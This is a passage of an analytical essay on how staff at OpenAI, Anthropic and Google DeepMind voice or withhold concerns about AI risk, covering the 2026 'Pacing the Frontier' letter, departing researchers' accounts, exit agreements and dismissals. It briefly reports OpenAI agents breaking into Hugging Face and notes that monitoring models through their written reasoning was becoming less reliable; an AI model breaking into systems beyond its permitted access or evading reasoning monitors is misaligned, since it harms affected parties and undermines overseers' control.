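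The signatories' views varied much less on what their own companies should do. None of the 70 proposes that their employer slow down by itself, and Saul Reynolds-Haertle of Anthropic rules it out: "We can't do this unless everyone does." Only one, Swante Scholz of Google, singles out "my company" as contributing to the danger. An anonymous Anthropic employee says the debate inside the companies is about whether AI will advance itself past human control "in two years or four". A debate on those terms has no obvious place for anyone who expects it to take fifty years, or who thinks the company should stop regardless.

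This supports the agenda version of the claim. In January Amodei argued that slowing down substantially was untenable because others would carry on, and in June Anthropic argued that a pause by one lab would achieve little. The commenters argue freely about a joint slowdown but don't discuss one company slowing down alone. However, people who sign a letter usually agree with its premises, and this one states that no company can easily slow down alone. Employees who disagreed had a reason not to sign, and so left no comment.

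### How one signature can release many

Many people can suddenly sign an open letter without any of them having changed their mind. In 1978, the sociologist Mark Granovetter explained how, using a model in which each person joins a collective action only after a certain number of others have. That number is the person's *threshold*.

Suppose five colleagues all agree with a letter. The first will sign once one other person has, the second once two have, and so on up to the fifth, who needs to see five names. Nobody signs at first, because the list is empty, and an outsider would conclude that nobody agrees. Then their leader signs. That is enough for the first colleague to sign, which makes two names, so the second signs too, and this continues until the list has six names. All five already agreed with the letter, but the outsider might now conclude that the leader persuaded them.

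The result can depend on a single person. If the second colleague's threshold were three instead of two, the process would stop after the leader and the first colleague, because nobody would be willing to sign third. Nearly identical groups can therefore produce lists of two and six names, so one company having a few times as many signatures as another is weak evidence that their staff differ.

A junior engineer with a threshold of zero would have started the same chain. But colleagues may count the leader's signature as more than one, since it also shows that signing won't anger the leader. If they count it as three, all five sign even with the higher threshold.

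Several signatories seem to have thought in these terms. John Schulman, the chief scientist of Thinking Machines, wrote that he signed because the statement "helps establish common knowledge" about the possible need to coordinate. Jeff Klingner of Google wrote that coordination becomes possible once people in China, the United States and the labs see that the others also want to slow down. The organizers of every letter except the 2023 one about Altman appear to have had a similar aim. Employees can also worry about what people outside the company will think. An OpenAI employee who posts as viemccoy told "accelerationist followers", who want AI to advance as fast as possible, that signing did not mean wanting to pause forever (quoted in Mowshowitz).

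Signatures did not surge after OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed the letter, as they should have if many employees had been waiting for their leaders' permission. The list grew 17%, from 1,134 names on the first day to 1,224 when Mowshowitz wrote about it a day later and 1,324 in early August, according to Willison. The most likely explanation is that people who needed to see a leader's name had already seen it, since the organizers must have gathered most signatures before publication. Public interest also fades quickly.

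The order of the names doesn't show who signed first, because the website lists chief scientists and founders at the top. The organizers may know when each person signed. If Anthropic's signatures jumped within hours of Amodei's while Google's did not, that would be good evidence that his signing made employees feel free to sign. If most of Anthropic's 533 signers signed before him, he joined an effort his employees already supported.

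### From June to September 2026

Public statements about pacing can at least be put in chronological order. The dates below come mostly from Axios, which also describes Anthropic as the first leading lab to call explicitly for a coordinated way to pause.

| Date | What happened |
|---|---|
| June 4 | Anthropic calls for a global mechanism to pause AI development |
| June | OpenAI's plan proposes an international organization that could slow development |
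| July 14 | Hassabis proposes a standards body to test the most advanced models |
| July 21 | OpenAI discloses that its agents broke into Hugging Face |
| Late July | Altman says that AI developers "may have to pace" progress |
| July 28 | Employees publish "Pacing the Frontier" |
| By July 29 | OpenAI and Anthropic endorse the letter |
| September 6 | Pachocki writes that he hopes voluntary slowdowns will become common |
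| September 8 | Jacob Coxon announces his resignation from Anthropic |
| Mid-September | News reports refer to pledges by OpenAI and Anthropic to slow down |

Leaders spoke before the letter came out. In June, Anthropic rejected an immediate unilateral pause and set conditions for a joint one. Several well-funded labs in several countries would have to stop under the same conditions, and each would have to be able to verify that the others had stopped (Quartz, 2026). The employees' request for international tools closely fits these conditions.

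Their appeal to Washington also had a precedent. That month, Amodei's *Policy on the AI Exponential* compared political institutions to Treebeard, the ancient, slow-moving tree in *The Lord of the Rings* whom two hobbits try to rouse to defend his forest. By mid-July all three chief executives had published proposals for outside testing under American leadership, according to Axios' *AI godfathers converge on regulations*. Amodei wanted a federal agency like the Federal Aviation Administration, Hassabis wanted an industry-funded body under federal supervision, and Altman wanted an international forum modeled on the International Atomic Energy Agency. Altman's proposal is the closest to the letter, as one might expect if OpenAI helped with the wording.

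By the time staff signed, their leaders had already made pacing a respectable subject and described the remedy, as the agenda version would predict. But leaders who speak first in public may have been listening to staff in private for months, and some evidence suggests that staff moved first at Anthropic. Amodei dismissed a substantial slowdown in January. On March 19, Joe Carlsmith, an Anthropic employee, published a long essay about restraining AI development for the sake of safety, which he links to in his comment on the letter. Anthropic changed its emphasis 11 weeks after the essay, when it called for a pause mechanism.

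The dates show that at least one employee didn't wait for permission, but not that Carlsmith or anyone else on the staff changed Amodei's mind. Curi quotes an unnamed OpenAI investor who said that chief executives must prioritize safety and embrace regulation to keep their best researchers, which might be why executives would listen to staff. A source close to the Trump administration, who was unhappy with OpenAI and may have exaggerated, complained that researchers had "neutered" the company in policy debates. Curi also found people close to the companies who said the change came about because executives had come to see some regulation as inevitable and wanted to influence the rules. OpenAI's dismissal of three employees in October showed that staff influence had limits.

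### Did the breach move everyone?

The Hugging Face breach is the obvious candidate for a common cause. It came a week before the letter, and Altman said it was the first security breach he had felt "viscerally". His remark about pacing followed within days. Mowshowitz had thought it too early to require a slowdown but became more open to one after the breach.

Yet the breach came too late to explain the proposals of June and early July. It may not explain the letter either, since collecting more than 1,100 names probably took time and the text doesn't mention the breach. Only Smith, among the 70 commenters, mentions it. OpenAI's employees should have felt the shock most strongly, but they signed at a third of Anthropic's rate. Some may have been embarrassed to bring up their own company's accident, and without a count from before July 21 nobody can tell how many of them the breach persuaded.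 The safest conclusion is that the breach made an existing idea urgent, particularly for Altman.

A gradual change fits the dates better than a single trigger. Anthropic reported in June that Claude was writing more than 80% of its code. In an internal survey of 130 employees that March, the typical respondent estimated producing about four times as much with AI as without it, according to Quartz. Executives and engineers were both watching this happen, and each group could see where it might lead without being told by the other. David Krueger, a researcher who founded an AI nonprofit, told Nolan that for many people the cause was probably "a general sense of uneasiness that a lot of things contribute to".

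### From asking Washington to slowing down

Pachocki went further than the letter he had signed. In *An Alien Mind* (2026), he wrote that no lab had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling responsibly at maximum speed for much longer. One of his technical reasons was that OpenAI mainly checks its models by reading the reasoning they write down before they answer, and its tests showed that this method was becoming less reliable. He promised that OpenAI would hold back further scaling on its own when necessary, and hoped for voluntary slowdowns until the industry had shared safety standards. In July, the signatories had stressed how strongly competition discourages any company from slowing down.

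He is hard to classify as either a leader or a member of staff. As chief scientist he co-wrote OpenAI's June plan with Altman, yet he signed a staff letter and argued from research results, as a worried employee might. His essay also shows how hard it would be to slow down. He explained that OpenAI was directing its research towards recursive self-improvement because he believed this was the only way to stay at the frontier. He did not think that greatly accelerating such research was the right collective choice.

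Two days later Coxon resigned, saying that neither OpenAI nor Anthropic was acting responsibly. Several colleagues who stayed at Anthropic endorsed his concerns, which Curi calls a remarkable show of solidarity, but they didn't all draw his conclusion. Hubinger, who had signed the same letter as Coxon in July, agreed that AI could kill everyone, but in the post that Axios quotes he also wrote that he believed "Anthropic is trying its best". The two researchers now disagreed in public about whether Anthropic was worth working for.

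Hornstein wrote in mid-September, in *Anthropic, OpenAI 'Pacing' Spooks Some Startup Customers*, that the two companies' promises to slow down had unsettled some customers and were alerting people well outside Silicon Valley and Washington to the risks. Others suspected the companies' motives. ABC News asked in *Anthropic and OpenAI sound the alarm on AI safety* (2026) what they had to gain. One answer is that strict rules might protect established companies, which can afford lawyers and compliance staff that startups can't. Employees who own shares would benefit too, so a shared financial interest could also explain why leaders and staff agreed, though it is a poor explanation in the case of Coxon, who left.

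Alex Bores, a New York legislator, accused technology companies of saying one thing while paying lobbyists to do the opposite, citing OpenAI's efforts against mandatory outside audits in several states. OpenAI later backed an auditing bill in California at the last minute. In November, Mills reported that Anthropic and OpenAI employees feared that some unreleased models were too unsafe to release. The letter had united more than a thousand people and most of their leaders in asking the government for a brake, but it let them postpone the question of whether their own company should already be using one.

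## Staff accounts of what was hard to say

Besides signing letters, some current and former staff have published their own accounts, and a few describe subjects that they or their colleagues found hard to raise. These accounts matter for the agenda version of the claim because only someone who was there can report that nobody brought a subject up.

Former employees' criticism of a company is easy to misread. The critic may have kept quiet while working there. But they may also have raised the objection and lost the argument, which shows that people could raise the subject, or they may have formed the opinion only after leaving, in which case they had nothing to hold back at the time.

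### OpenAI: safety, jobs and subpoenas

Jan Leike and Ilya Sutskever led OpenAI's superalignment team, which worked on controlling AI systems more capable than people. Both resigned in May 2024, and Leike explained his reasons in posts on X. He wrote that he had disagreed with OpenAI's leaders about the company's priorities for some time, that his team had struggled to get enough computing power, and that safety had come second to "shiny products". Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, replied that he agreed the company had a lot more to do.

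Leike had therefore raised his concern, and he complained that doing so changed too little. He blamed priorities and resources, not a taboo. Altman's framing could have affected those priorities, because he had presented releasing products as a way to make AI safer. On that view, a team that wants computing power for research is competing with another safety measure. But a company with such a popular chatbot would have been short of computing power whatever its chief executive had written about risk.

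Leike joined Anthropic later that month. His move made OpenAI's staff slightly less worried on average and Anthropic's slightly more, although neither chief executive had changed his mind.

Tom Cunningham studied jobs and the economy at OpenAI until he left in September 2025. Wired reported, citing four people familiar with the matter, that OpenAI had become more guarded about releasing studies of AI's possible economic harms, according to Particle.news' *OpenAI Faces Scrutiny Over Economic Research as Departures Highlight Publishing Limits*. Cunningham told colleagues in a parting message that his team faced a growing tension between rigorous analysis and acting as a de facto advocacy arm for the company, according to the part of Wired's report reproduced in beSpacific's *OpenAI Staffer Quits, Alleging Company's Economic Research Is Drifting Into AI Advocacy*. At least one other member of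 the team had also left.

Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, responded to these concerns in a Slack message to staff. He denied that people should avoid hard subjects. But he argued that OpenAI was an actor in the world as well as a research institution, so it should raise problems and also "build the solutions".

Kwon's argument sounds reasonable, but it makes some research harder to publish. An economist might find that AI will put many office workers out of a job but have no solution to offer. The economist could still publish, but Kwon's message makes the paper look unfinished. Detert and Edmondson found that many employees already assume they need solid data or a solution before they speak up, and Kwon, a senior executive, told OpenAI's staff something similar.

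Kwon wrote the message after Cunningham left, so it can't have caused his departure, though it may describe an attitude already common among executives. Commercial interest is a simpler explanation, since a company that sells AI to employers has reason to dislike papers about job losses, whoever runs it. OpenAI said its economists still publish rigorous analysis. Cunningham declined to comment to Wired, so the public knows his own message only through other people.

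His case also does not fit well with the idea that employees can safely say whatever their leader says. Altman was still publicly predicting job losses at the time, so OpenAI's economists should have had little trouble discussing them if their chief executive's example were enough.

A month after Cunningham left, Joshua Achiam, OpenAI's head of mission alignment, criticized the company publicly and kept his job. Fortune (2025) reports that Nathan Calvin, general counsel of Encode, a nonprofit with three full-time employees, had accused OpenAI of using its lawsuit with Musk as a pretext to intimidate critics during the debate over SB 53, California's AI transparency law. The founder of another small nonprofit, the Midas Project, had also received a subpoena, a legal demand for documents. Achiam responded in a personal capacity and began by saying that doing so was "possibly a risk to my whole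 career".

His criticism, quoted in The Decoder, was mild. He wrote that this didn't seem great. He also appealed to OpenAI's mission, arguing that a company with a duty to all of humanity should not become a frightening power. As with OpenAI's charter, an employee could use the leaders' own language to object without sounding disloyal.

In early 2026 OpenAI broke up Achiam's team, moved its seven employees elsewhere and made him "chief futurist", according to Platformer's *OpenAI disbanded its mission alignment team*. He had criticized the company a few months earlier, but the timing is weak evidence of punishment, and he kept a senior title. *任期不足半年，OpenAI首席未来学家宣布将离职* (秦, 2026) reports that Achiam announced in July that he would leave on the 24th after nine years, for no particular reason.

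Achiam had dissented before. He testified in the lawsuit between Musk and Altman that Musk had once called him a jackass in front of colleagues during a heated argument about AI safety. Several colleagues thanked him afterwards, including Amodei, who then worked at OpenAI. He also received a golden donkey trophy with an inscription encouraging him to keep being a jackass for safety. Rewarding someone for contradicting Musk makes it easier for others to speak up, though Achiam's warning about his career suggests that by 2025 he was less sure dissent would be rewarded.

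Many OpenAI employees may have said nothing about the subpoenas because they hadn't heard of them, in which case neither fear nor leaders' framing of risk is needed to explain their silence. Mowshowitz, writing as thezvi in *OpenAI #15*, quotes Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, who suspected that almost nobody at the company knew about them.

### Anthropic: doubts about the good guys

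Vendrov kept his doubts about Anthropic's approach to alignment to himself after losing the arguments about it. He seems to have taken another, vaguer worry elsewhere. At 2 am one night, he wondered why Anthropic and OpenAI had both given their models the personality of what someone on Twitter called a traumatized bureaucrat. He thought this obedient, cautious character was the one most useful to the powerful. He wrote in his journal that this was bad, though he didn't know why, and then talked about it on the phone with the stranger who had posted the comment.

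It's hard to see whom he should have told at work. His worry wasn't about a fault in the product or a way AI could cause extinction, and he had no experiment to support it. Anthropic was teaching staff to be careful about outsiders, and an FBI agent had warned them about foreign spies at an all-hands meeting. He considered reporting one of his phone calls to the security team, but decided he had revealed nothing confidential. Still, people everywhere have vague worries at 2 am that they don't share with colleagues, and he was already somewhat burned out when he joined.

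Vendrov was more direct with his manager, complaining that he wasn't getting to work on the projects he believed in. The manager told him to work longer hours so that he could do both those projects and what the company needed. Nobody told Vendrov to stop speaking up, but the answer turned a disagreement about what Anthropic should be doing into a question about how hard he was willing to work.

In a companion essay, *Anthropic are the Good Guys*, Vendrov (2026) offers a theory of what holds the company together. He thinks that thousands of people can coordinate on only about five words, and that Anthropic's are "we are the good guys". He argues that the company will do almost anything that increases its power, as long as this doesn't make it look worse than Altman. He believes that many employees are sincerely trying to do good, and that they also want to look good to one another and to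 themselves.

If he is right, a proposal to stop building AI is awkward at Anthropic because colleagues may hear it as an accusation, largely regardless of its merits. But the essay is more interpretation than memory. He imagines the founders in a tent at a festival, deciding to start the company, and admits that he doesn't know how it happened. He also hasn't worked at Anthropic since 2023.

Shaya Zarkesh joined Anthropic in October 2024, more than a year after the events Vendrov describes. He came to lead an internal research infrastructure team and left around the end of August 2026. *A Letter to My Former Colleagues* (Zarkesh, 2026) starts from a belief he once shared, that Anthropic is more likely than its rivals to do good. Anyone who believes this has an altruistic reason to keep Anthropic ahead, so a decision that might lose the company its lead needs an unusually strong justification.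 Zarkesh was disturbed by how strong that justification seemed to have to be.

He then argues that Anthropic has an incentive to keep thinking badly of its rivals, especially Altman and OpenAI, because it justifies pushing AI forward largely by saying that it can't trust others to lead. If employees decided that OpenAI had become responsible, Anthropic's speed would be harder to defend. Good news about a competitor's safety work would therefore be unwelcome to people who had joined Anthropic to make AI safe.

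Zarkesh's recent example is OpenAI's publication of its models' perplexity losses, which measure how well a model predicts text and are among the most closely guarded figures at any leading AI company. He considered this a real conciliatory gesture that could help the companies agree on how to pace development. IT之家's *Anthropic离职研究员：阿莫迪和奥尔特曼不妨坐下来好好谈谈* (2026), citing Business Insider, reports that he criticized Amodei for giving the disclosure only one sentence. But Zarkesh also allows that OpenAI might favor a pacing agreement based on perplexity because it would suit OpenAI's competitive position. An Anthropic employee could therefore be biased against the offer and still be right to distrust it.

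According to IT之家, he called the company's culture a "hive mind" while he still worked there, and he doesn't describe holding back his views. He says he didn't see how motivated his own reasoning was until he left. He found it deeply unsettling to consider that work he was proud of might have made the world worse, and his intelligent, well-meaning colleagues shared many of his biases. An anonymous survey would not have detected this, because he would have sincerely given the answer that his employer's strategy implied.

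This makes him one of the few witnesses for the version of the claim that concerns what employees believe. However, he may have held the belief before he arrived, since he writes that it was much of what motivated him to join. After leaving, he had hundreds of conversations with employees of other labs, people in AI safety and journalists. If colleagues at Anthropic could influence his judgment, these people, many of whom compete with Anthropic or criticize it, could also have influenced his new opinion. He nevertheless praises Amodei's care for the world and credits the company with delaying its next large training run.

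Mrinank Sharma, who led Anthropic's safeguards research team, left in February 2026 with a much vaguer complaint. In a letter quoted in Briefly's *Anthropic Researcher Quits in Cryptic Public Letter*, he told colleagues that they constantly faced pressure "to set aside what matters most". Landymore, in *Doom and Gloom*, called the letter painfully devoid of specifics. Sharma later explained in *Why I Left Anthropic* that he had only wanted to say an honest goodbye and hadn't expected so many people to read it. Colleagues may have known which pressures he meant, but nobody else can tell whether they came from Amodei, customers or deadlines.

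Joe Carlsmith's experience suggests that Anthropic tolerates at least some public discussion of whether people should work there. In November 2025, about two weeks before he started there, he published *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic*, which discusses whether people worried about AI safety should take jobs at the leading AI companies. He wrote that he spoke only for himself and that he had shown the post to Anthropic's communications staff before publishing. Readers can't tell whether the staff's comments changed anything, or whether he wrote more cautiously because he knew they would read it.

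### Google DeepMind: military work and publishing

Google DeepMind employees have complained more about what Google does with their work than about how their leader describes catastrophe. Time magazine reported in August 2024 that about 200 of them, or 5% of the staff, had signed an internal letter in May asking Google to end its contracts with military organizations. They argued that such work damaged the company's position as a leader in responsible AI and went against its published AI principles. At a staff meeting in June, the chief operating officer, Lila Ibrahim, answered that DeepMind would not design or deploy AI for weapons or mass surveillance. Some signatories told Time they had still received no meaningful response.

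Employees could raise this subject, since 200 of them did so in writing and an executive answered in front of the staff. They also based a strong argument on the company's own promises. In February 2025 Google removed from its principles the pledge not to use AI for weapons or surveillance. Hassabis co-wrote the announcement, which argued that democracies should lead in AI. After that, an employee who opposed military work could no longer say that it broke the company's rules. They had to argue that it was wrong in itself, against a leader who had just presented working with democratic governments as responsible.

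The objections continued after that. A year later, Google employees joined OpenAI's in supporting Anthropic against the Pentagon. In the passage of their letter that Reece (2026) reproduces, they said they aimed to create "shared understanding and solidarity", which suggests that they didn't already know what their colleagues thought.

Restrictions on publishing are a clearer case of things staff could not say, at least to outsiders. In April 2025 the Financial Times, which had interviewed seven current and former researchers, reported that DeepMind had made it harder to publish. The company could delay papers on generative AI for six months if it considered them strategic. Some of the researchers said it was especially reluctant to release work that would help competitors or make Google's Gemini models look worse than others. A person close to the company denied that it blocked papers on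 security weaknesses.

The researchers blamed competition for the difficulty of publishing unflattering results, and Hassabis's description of risk seems to have had little to do with it. He has presented AI as a scientific project that deserves care, which if anything should make people more willing to publish such results. Google's executives also had a struggling chatbot to protect after the release of ChatGPT.

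Hassabis stepped down as chief executive in August 2026, according to Fortune (2026). If staff concerns change under a new leader while Google's contracts and publishing rules stay the same, that would be better evidence of a leader's influence than any of these accounts. Babenko and colleagues used similar changes of chief executive to study donations.

### One witness, two companies

Most of these writers compare a company with what they think it should be. Jacob Coxon can compare two companies, because he did research at both OpenAI and Anthropic over three years. He thought that OpenAI's staff had not grasped how much was at stake, and that Anthropic's staff had but felt locked in a race.

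Coxon described both companies and presumably applied the same standard to each. Accounts from two people might differ only because they had different standards for what counts as taking risk seriously. When Leike left OpenAI in 2024, he also urged his colleagues there to act with the seriousness their work deserved, which suggests that he saw a similar lack of concern.

However, Coxon worked at OpenAI first and at Anthropic more recently, when the models were more capable and the whole industry was more worried. Someone who had made the opposite move might have found Anthropic complacent in 2024 and OpenAI alarmed in 2026. Coxon may also have become more worried himself, and so noticed other people's worries more.

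He could judge his OpenAI colleagues only by what they said and did, so an engineer who was frightened but found the subject embarrassing would have looked to him much like one who never thought about it. The accounts differ on this. The OpenAI employee who wrote online that for most people a job is just a job doesn't think a taboo is needed to explain why colleagues don't settle their disagreements about extinction. The same employee says that most of those who left over existential risk felt sidelined or unhappy.

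Coxon describes a thought that stops people at Anthropic from acting on their fear. In the post that Nolan quotes, Coxon asked researchers whether they should keep their heads down because "it's happening anyway". Amodei has made a more careful version of this argument, but Coxon doesn't claim that staff learned it from Amodei. Many could have reached it by reading the news about any other AI company.

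Hubinger and Marks, former colleagues of Coxon who are still at Anthropic, publicly backed him after his warning. In November, on the day of Anthropic's stock market debut, Coxon spoke outside its headquarters to more than 100 protesters who wanted a ban on recursive self-improvement, according to Nolan.

### Does the leader's frame predict the awkward subject?

The accounts suggest that alarmed employees would feel out of place under a leader who plays down catastrophe. Under a leader who says that responsible people must stay at the front, alarm would be normal, but asking whether the company ought to be building AI at all would be awkward. This pattern gives no clear prediction for Google DeepMind, because its leader framed risk mildly and its staff had a second set of bosses.

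| Company | Frame | Subject that should be awkward | Account that fits | Counterexample |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Risks are manageable, and wide access makes AI safer | Alarm about catastrophe | Coxon: staff had not absorbed the stakes | Achiam publicly criticized the subpoenas in October 2025 and was still on staff in July 2026 |
| OpenAI | The company should build solutions | Harm with no solution attached | Cunningham: economic research was drifting into advocacy | Kwon told staff that they could discuss hard subjects |
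| Anthropic | Responsible people must stay ahead | Whether to build this at all | Zarkesh: losing the lead seemed almost impossible to justify | Hubinger and Marks publicly backed Coxon while still employed |
| Google DeepMind | AI is a scientific project that needs care | No clear prediction | Researchers: papers that hurt Gemini were hard to publish | About 200 employees signed a letter against military contracts |

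Achiam's case is evidence against a general fear of speaking at OpenAI more than against the specific prediction about alarm, because he objected to legal tactics and did not warn of catastrophe. The OpenAI employees who called for a slowdown in their comments on the July letter are more relevant, since they made alarming statements under their own names. But Altman had begun to talk about pacing by then, so their comments don't show how such statements would have been received a year earlier. Leike's case goes back that far, and he had raised his concern with OpenAI's leaders long before he resigned.

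Hubinger and Marks are weaker counterexamples than they appear. The pattern predicts that Anthropic employees will find it easy to say that AI could kill everyone, which both of them said. Marks also listed fear of "less responsible" competitors among the reasons companies keep building. He may have been describing this reasoning without endorsing it, but he didn't ask Anthropic to stop. A real counterexample would be a current employee who publicly argued that Anthropic should stop even if its rivals continued. None of the 22 Anthropic employees who commented on the July letter argued this.

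Kwon's assurance is also weak evidence, because executives seldom announce that a subject is forbidden. It would be stronger evidence if OpenAI's economists had since published a study of severe job losses that offered no remedy.

Financial interests could explain much of the same pattern, even without the leaders' framing. Papers about job losses could upset OpenAI's customers, stopping would ruin Anthropic's business, and an unflattering comparison could drive users away from Google. On this view, employees find it hard to say whatever would most hurt their company's business, and the leaders' essays only give them polite reasons for not saying it.

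The commercial explanation accounts less well for how freely Anthropic's staff discuss extinction. A company that sells software to banks would not obviously benefit from its safety researchers saying that successors to its products might cause human extinction. Skeptics reply that such warnings make the technology sound powerful, and Huamani (2026) notes in *‘Gambling with our lives’* that Coxon denied his fears were a marketing stunt. Even so, advertising is a poor explanation for why staff discuss extinction over lunch. Anthropic's leaders and the people they hired probably made the subject easier to discuss than business reasons alone would have.

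### Who writes these accounts

Former employees wrote most of the accounts above, and people who resign over a disagreement are not typical of their colleagues. Zarkesh says that few people leave Anthropic, so anyone who does is unusual. Those who leave in protest can also reach far more people than those who leave for personal reasons. Huamani reports that Coxon's posts reached more than 100 million people overnight.

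Reporters can also make departures look more alike than they were. Axios' *OpenAI sheds senior execs in pre-IPO refresh* (2026) includes Achiam in a string of departures from OpenAI's safety and alignment teams. This is accurate, but readers could easily infer that he left in protest. He said he had no particular reason for leaving, though he may have said so out of tact.

Confidentiality removes the details that would matter most. Vendrov says he chose emotionally intense moments partly because sharing them didn't violate the spirit of the agreements he had signed. His account therefore includes the croissants and an awkward pause at lunch, but not what people said when they decided whether to train a larger model. Those discussions could make Anthropic look better or worse. Current employees have to be even more careful, particularly at OpenAI since it dismissed three safety researchers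 in October 2026.

People who felt free to speak rarely write about it. Suppose that 500 of a company's 5,000 employees found an important subject hard to raise. If one in 100 of them publishes an account, and just one of the other 4,500 employees does, readers will see five accounts of silence and one of openness, even though 90% of employees had no such difficulty. These proportions are invented and nobody knows the real ones, so readers can't tell from the number of critical accounts how common silence is at any of these companies.

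Details that go against a writer's own argument deserve more trust. Vendrov had reason to describe Anthropic's leaders as closed to criticism, but he wrote that they were very responsive to it. Zarkesh thinks that the company may have made the world worse, but still believes that Amodei cares deeply about it. Neither says that anyone ordered him to keep quiet. So even if a company removed every formal obstacle to speaking, employees like them could still have doubts that they don't voice or don't yet recognize.

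## Contracts, dismissals and other limits on speech

Employees may keep quiet simply because they signed a contract that forbids them to speak or saw a colleague lose a job, rather than because of anything in a chief executive's essays. If penalties explain most of the silence at AI companies, staff would avoid subjects they are forbidden to discuss, or that might annoy someone who can dismiss them, however their leaders described risk.

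### OpenAI's exit agreements

Until May 2024, OpenAI asked departing employees to sign a lifelong non-disparagement agreement. Vox, which exposed the practice that month, reported that the agreement also forbade them to mention that it existed. The equity terms let OpenAI cancel their *vested equity*, the stake in the company they had already earned, unless they signed a general release of legal claims within 60 days of leaving. The release OpenAI then gave them included the promise never to criticize the company. An employee could therefore accept terms that sounded routine on joining, and learn only on leaving that refusing to make this promise could mean losing the equity.

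Some employees leaving OpenAI would have lost most of what they owned if they refused to sign a non-disparagement agreement. Daniel Kokotajlo, who worked on governance there, refused to sign and said the equity he stood to lose was about 85% of his family's net worth.

The day after the story appeared, Altman wrote on X that OpenAI had never taken back anyone's vested equity and never would, that the provision should not have been in any document, and that he hadn't known about it. He called it one of the few times he had been "genuinely embarrassed" running the company. Vox then published company documents from 2023, signed by Altman, that gave OpenAI the power to cancel equity. He may have signed them without reading that part. OpenAI soon told former employees that it would not cancel their equity, and it released them from the non-disparagement promise unless the company had made the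 same promise to them.

Altman said OpenAI had never used the power, but a threat can keep people quiet without being carried out. The silence of people who left OpenAI before May 2024 is therefore almost no evidence of what they thought. They weren't allowed to say whether they were content or protecting their savings.

The agreements didn't silence everyone. Jan Leike criticized OpenAI within days of resigning, and Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Exodus* lists among Leike's complaints that the company had broken a public promise of computing power for his team. But Leike's reputation got him a job at Anthropic the same month.

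OpenAI's withdrawal of the threat was a rough test of how much the threat had mattered. Criticism from former staff increased, but less than would be expected if contracts had been the main obstacle. Several former employees signed a public letter within two weeks, and in April 2025 twelve asked a court to hear their objections to OpenAI's plan to restructure. They were a small share of the people who had already left. However, OpenAI's confidentiality rules stayed in force, so former employees could now say that the company was reckless but often could not describe what had convinced them.

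Anthropic had also included non-disparagement clauses in some of its severance agreements. Sam McCandlish, one of its founders, acknowledged this in July 2024 and said the company would not enforce them. Since both companies used such clauses, they can't easily explain why Anthropic's staff seem to have discussed extinction more freely than OpenAI's, although OpenAI's clauses were much harsher.

### The "Right to Warn" letter

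In June 2024, 13 people published "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence". Eleven were current or former OpenAI employees and two came from Google DeepMind, according to Platformer's *What aren’t the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?*. They argued that while governments did so little to oversee AI companies, employees were "among the few people who can hold them accountable", as quoted in The Financial Gazette's *OpenAI employees want protections to speak out on ‘serious risks’ of AI*. They added that ordinary whistleblower laws focus on illegal acts, while many of the risks that worried them were legal.

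The letter, which VentureBeat's *More OpenAI researchers slam company on safety* reprints, asks the companies to accept four principles:

1. They should not forbid employees to criticize them over risks, or punish such criticism by withholding equity.
2. They should set up a way to raise concerns anonymously with the board, regulators and a suitable independent organization.
3. They should support open criticism, and let staff take concerns about risk to the public as long as they protect trade secrets.
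4. They should not retaliate against employees who publish confidential information about risks after other channels have failed.

The fourth request was the hardest for a company to grant, because each employee would decide when the other channels had failed. The company would have to trust thousands of people to judge when to publish its secrets. But refusing would mean asking employees who had discovered something terrible to keep quiet even after their managers had ignored it.

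The five OpenAI signatories who gave their names had already left the company, and the four who still worked there signed anonymously, as one would expect if OpenAI's staff feared for their jobs. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind was the only current employee of any company to sign by name. Two years later, hundreds of OpenAI employees signed "Pacing the Frontier" by name, with their company's support.

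Platformer found the accusations short on detail. Kokotajlo's only specific complaint in The New York Times was that some employees believed Microsoft had released a version of GPT-4 in its search engine without proper testing, which Microsoft denied. Platformer suggested confidentiality agreements might be the reason. That is possible, but people with no detailed accusations to make would have written much the same letter, so readers couldn't tell from the text how much the signatories were holding back.

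The companies granted part of what the letter asked for. OpenAI removed the harshest exit terms, set up an anonymous hotline, and in October 2024 published its policy on raising concerns. In mid-2025 the Future of Life Institute found that no other leading AI company had published its full policy. In the October 2024 version of its safety policy, Anthropic promised to let staff report violations of it anonymously and not to use non-disparagement terms that would discourage them from raising safety concerns. No leading company appears to have accepted the fourth request.

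A hotline is most useful to an employee who has seen something specific, such as a manager telling the team to skip a safety test. Employees probably wouldn't call it to say that the company's whole strategy is a mistake, since that is an opinion and there would be nothing to investigate.

### Rules at Google DeepMind

Google DeepMind restricts where its staff can work next as well as what they can publish. Business Insider reported in April 2025 that the company's contracts kept some of its British staff from joining a competitor for up to a year after they left, usually on full pay. California doesn't enforce such agreements, so an unhappy researcher in San Francisco can join a rival much sooner than one in London.

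These rules limit what outsiders learn about Google's models, but they have much less effect on what staff say about catastrophe in general. A researcher who can't publish an unflattering test of Gemini can still write that AI might kill everyone, as Nanda has more or less done. If few of Nanda's colleagues say such things, the publishing rules don't explain it well.

### The October 2026 dismissals

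OpenAI's dismissal of three safety researchers is the best recent evidence for the view that staff fear penalties. The Wall Street Journal reported on October 1, 2026, that the company had fired Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang. Korbak and Balesni had worked on OpenAI's investigation of the Hugging Face breach, and Korbak was the technical contact for METR, the nonprofit OpenAI had invited to examine it. Wang helped lead the company's work on safety cases, which are structured arguments that a system is safe enough to use.

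OpenAI said that the three safety researchers it fired had mishandled sensitive information. A spokesperson described a "pattern of misconduct" that went beyond sharing information with an outside evaluator, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Fired Safety Researchers Deny Misconduct* (2026). The company did not say which policies the researchers had broken or directly answer a question about how it protects people who raise concerns. ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026) quotes a company statement that the firings "were not about safety concerns or speaking out".

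The researchers gave three different accounts:

| Researcher | Reason the researcher reports hearing | The researcher's reply |
|---|---|---|
| Korbak | The way he communicated with METR | Talking to METR was his job, and nobody gave him details or put anything in writing |
| Balesni | Speaking too much to outside safety organizations | He removed sensitive details, kept his managers informed and never shared intellectual property |
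| Wang | Opening an executive's email | She had access for recruiting, had asked the IT department to remove it, and reported the mistake within minutes |

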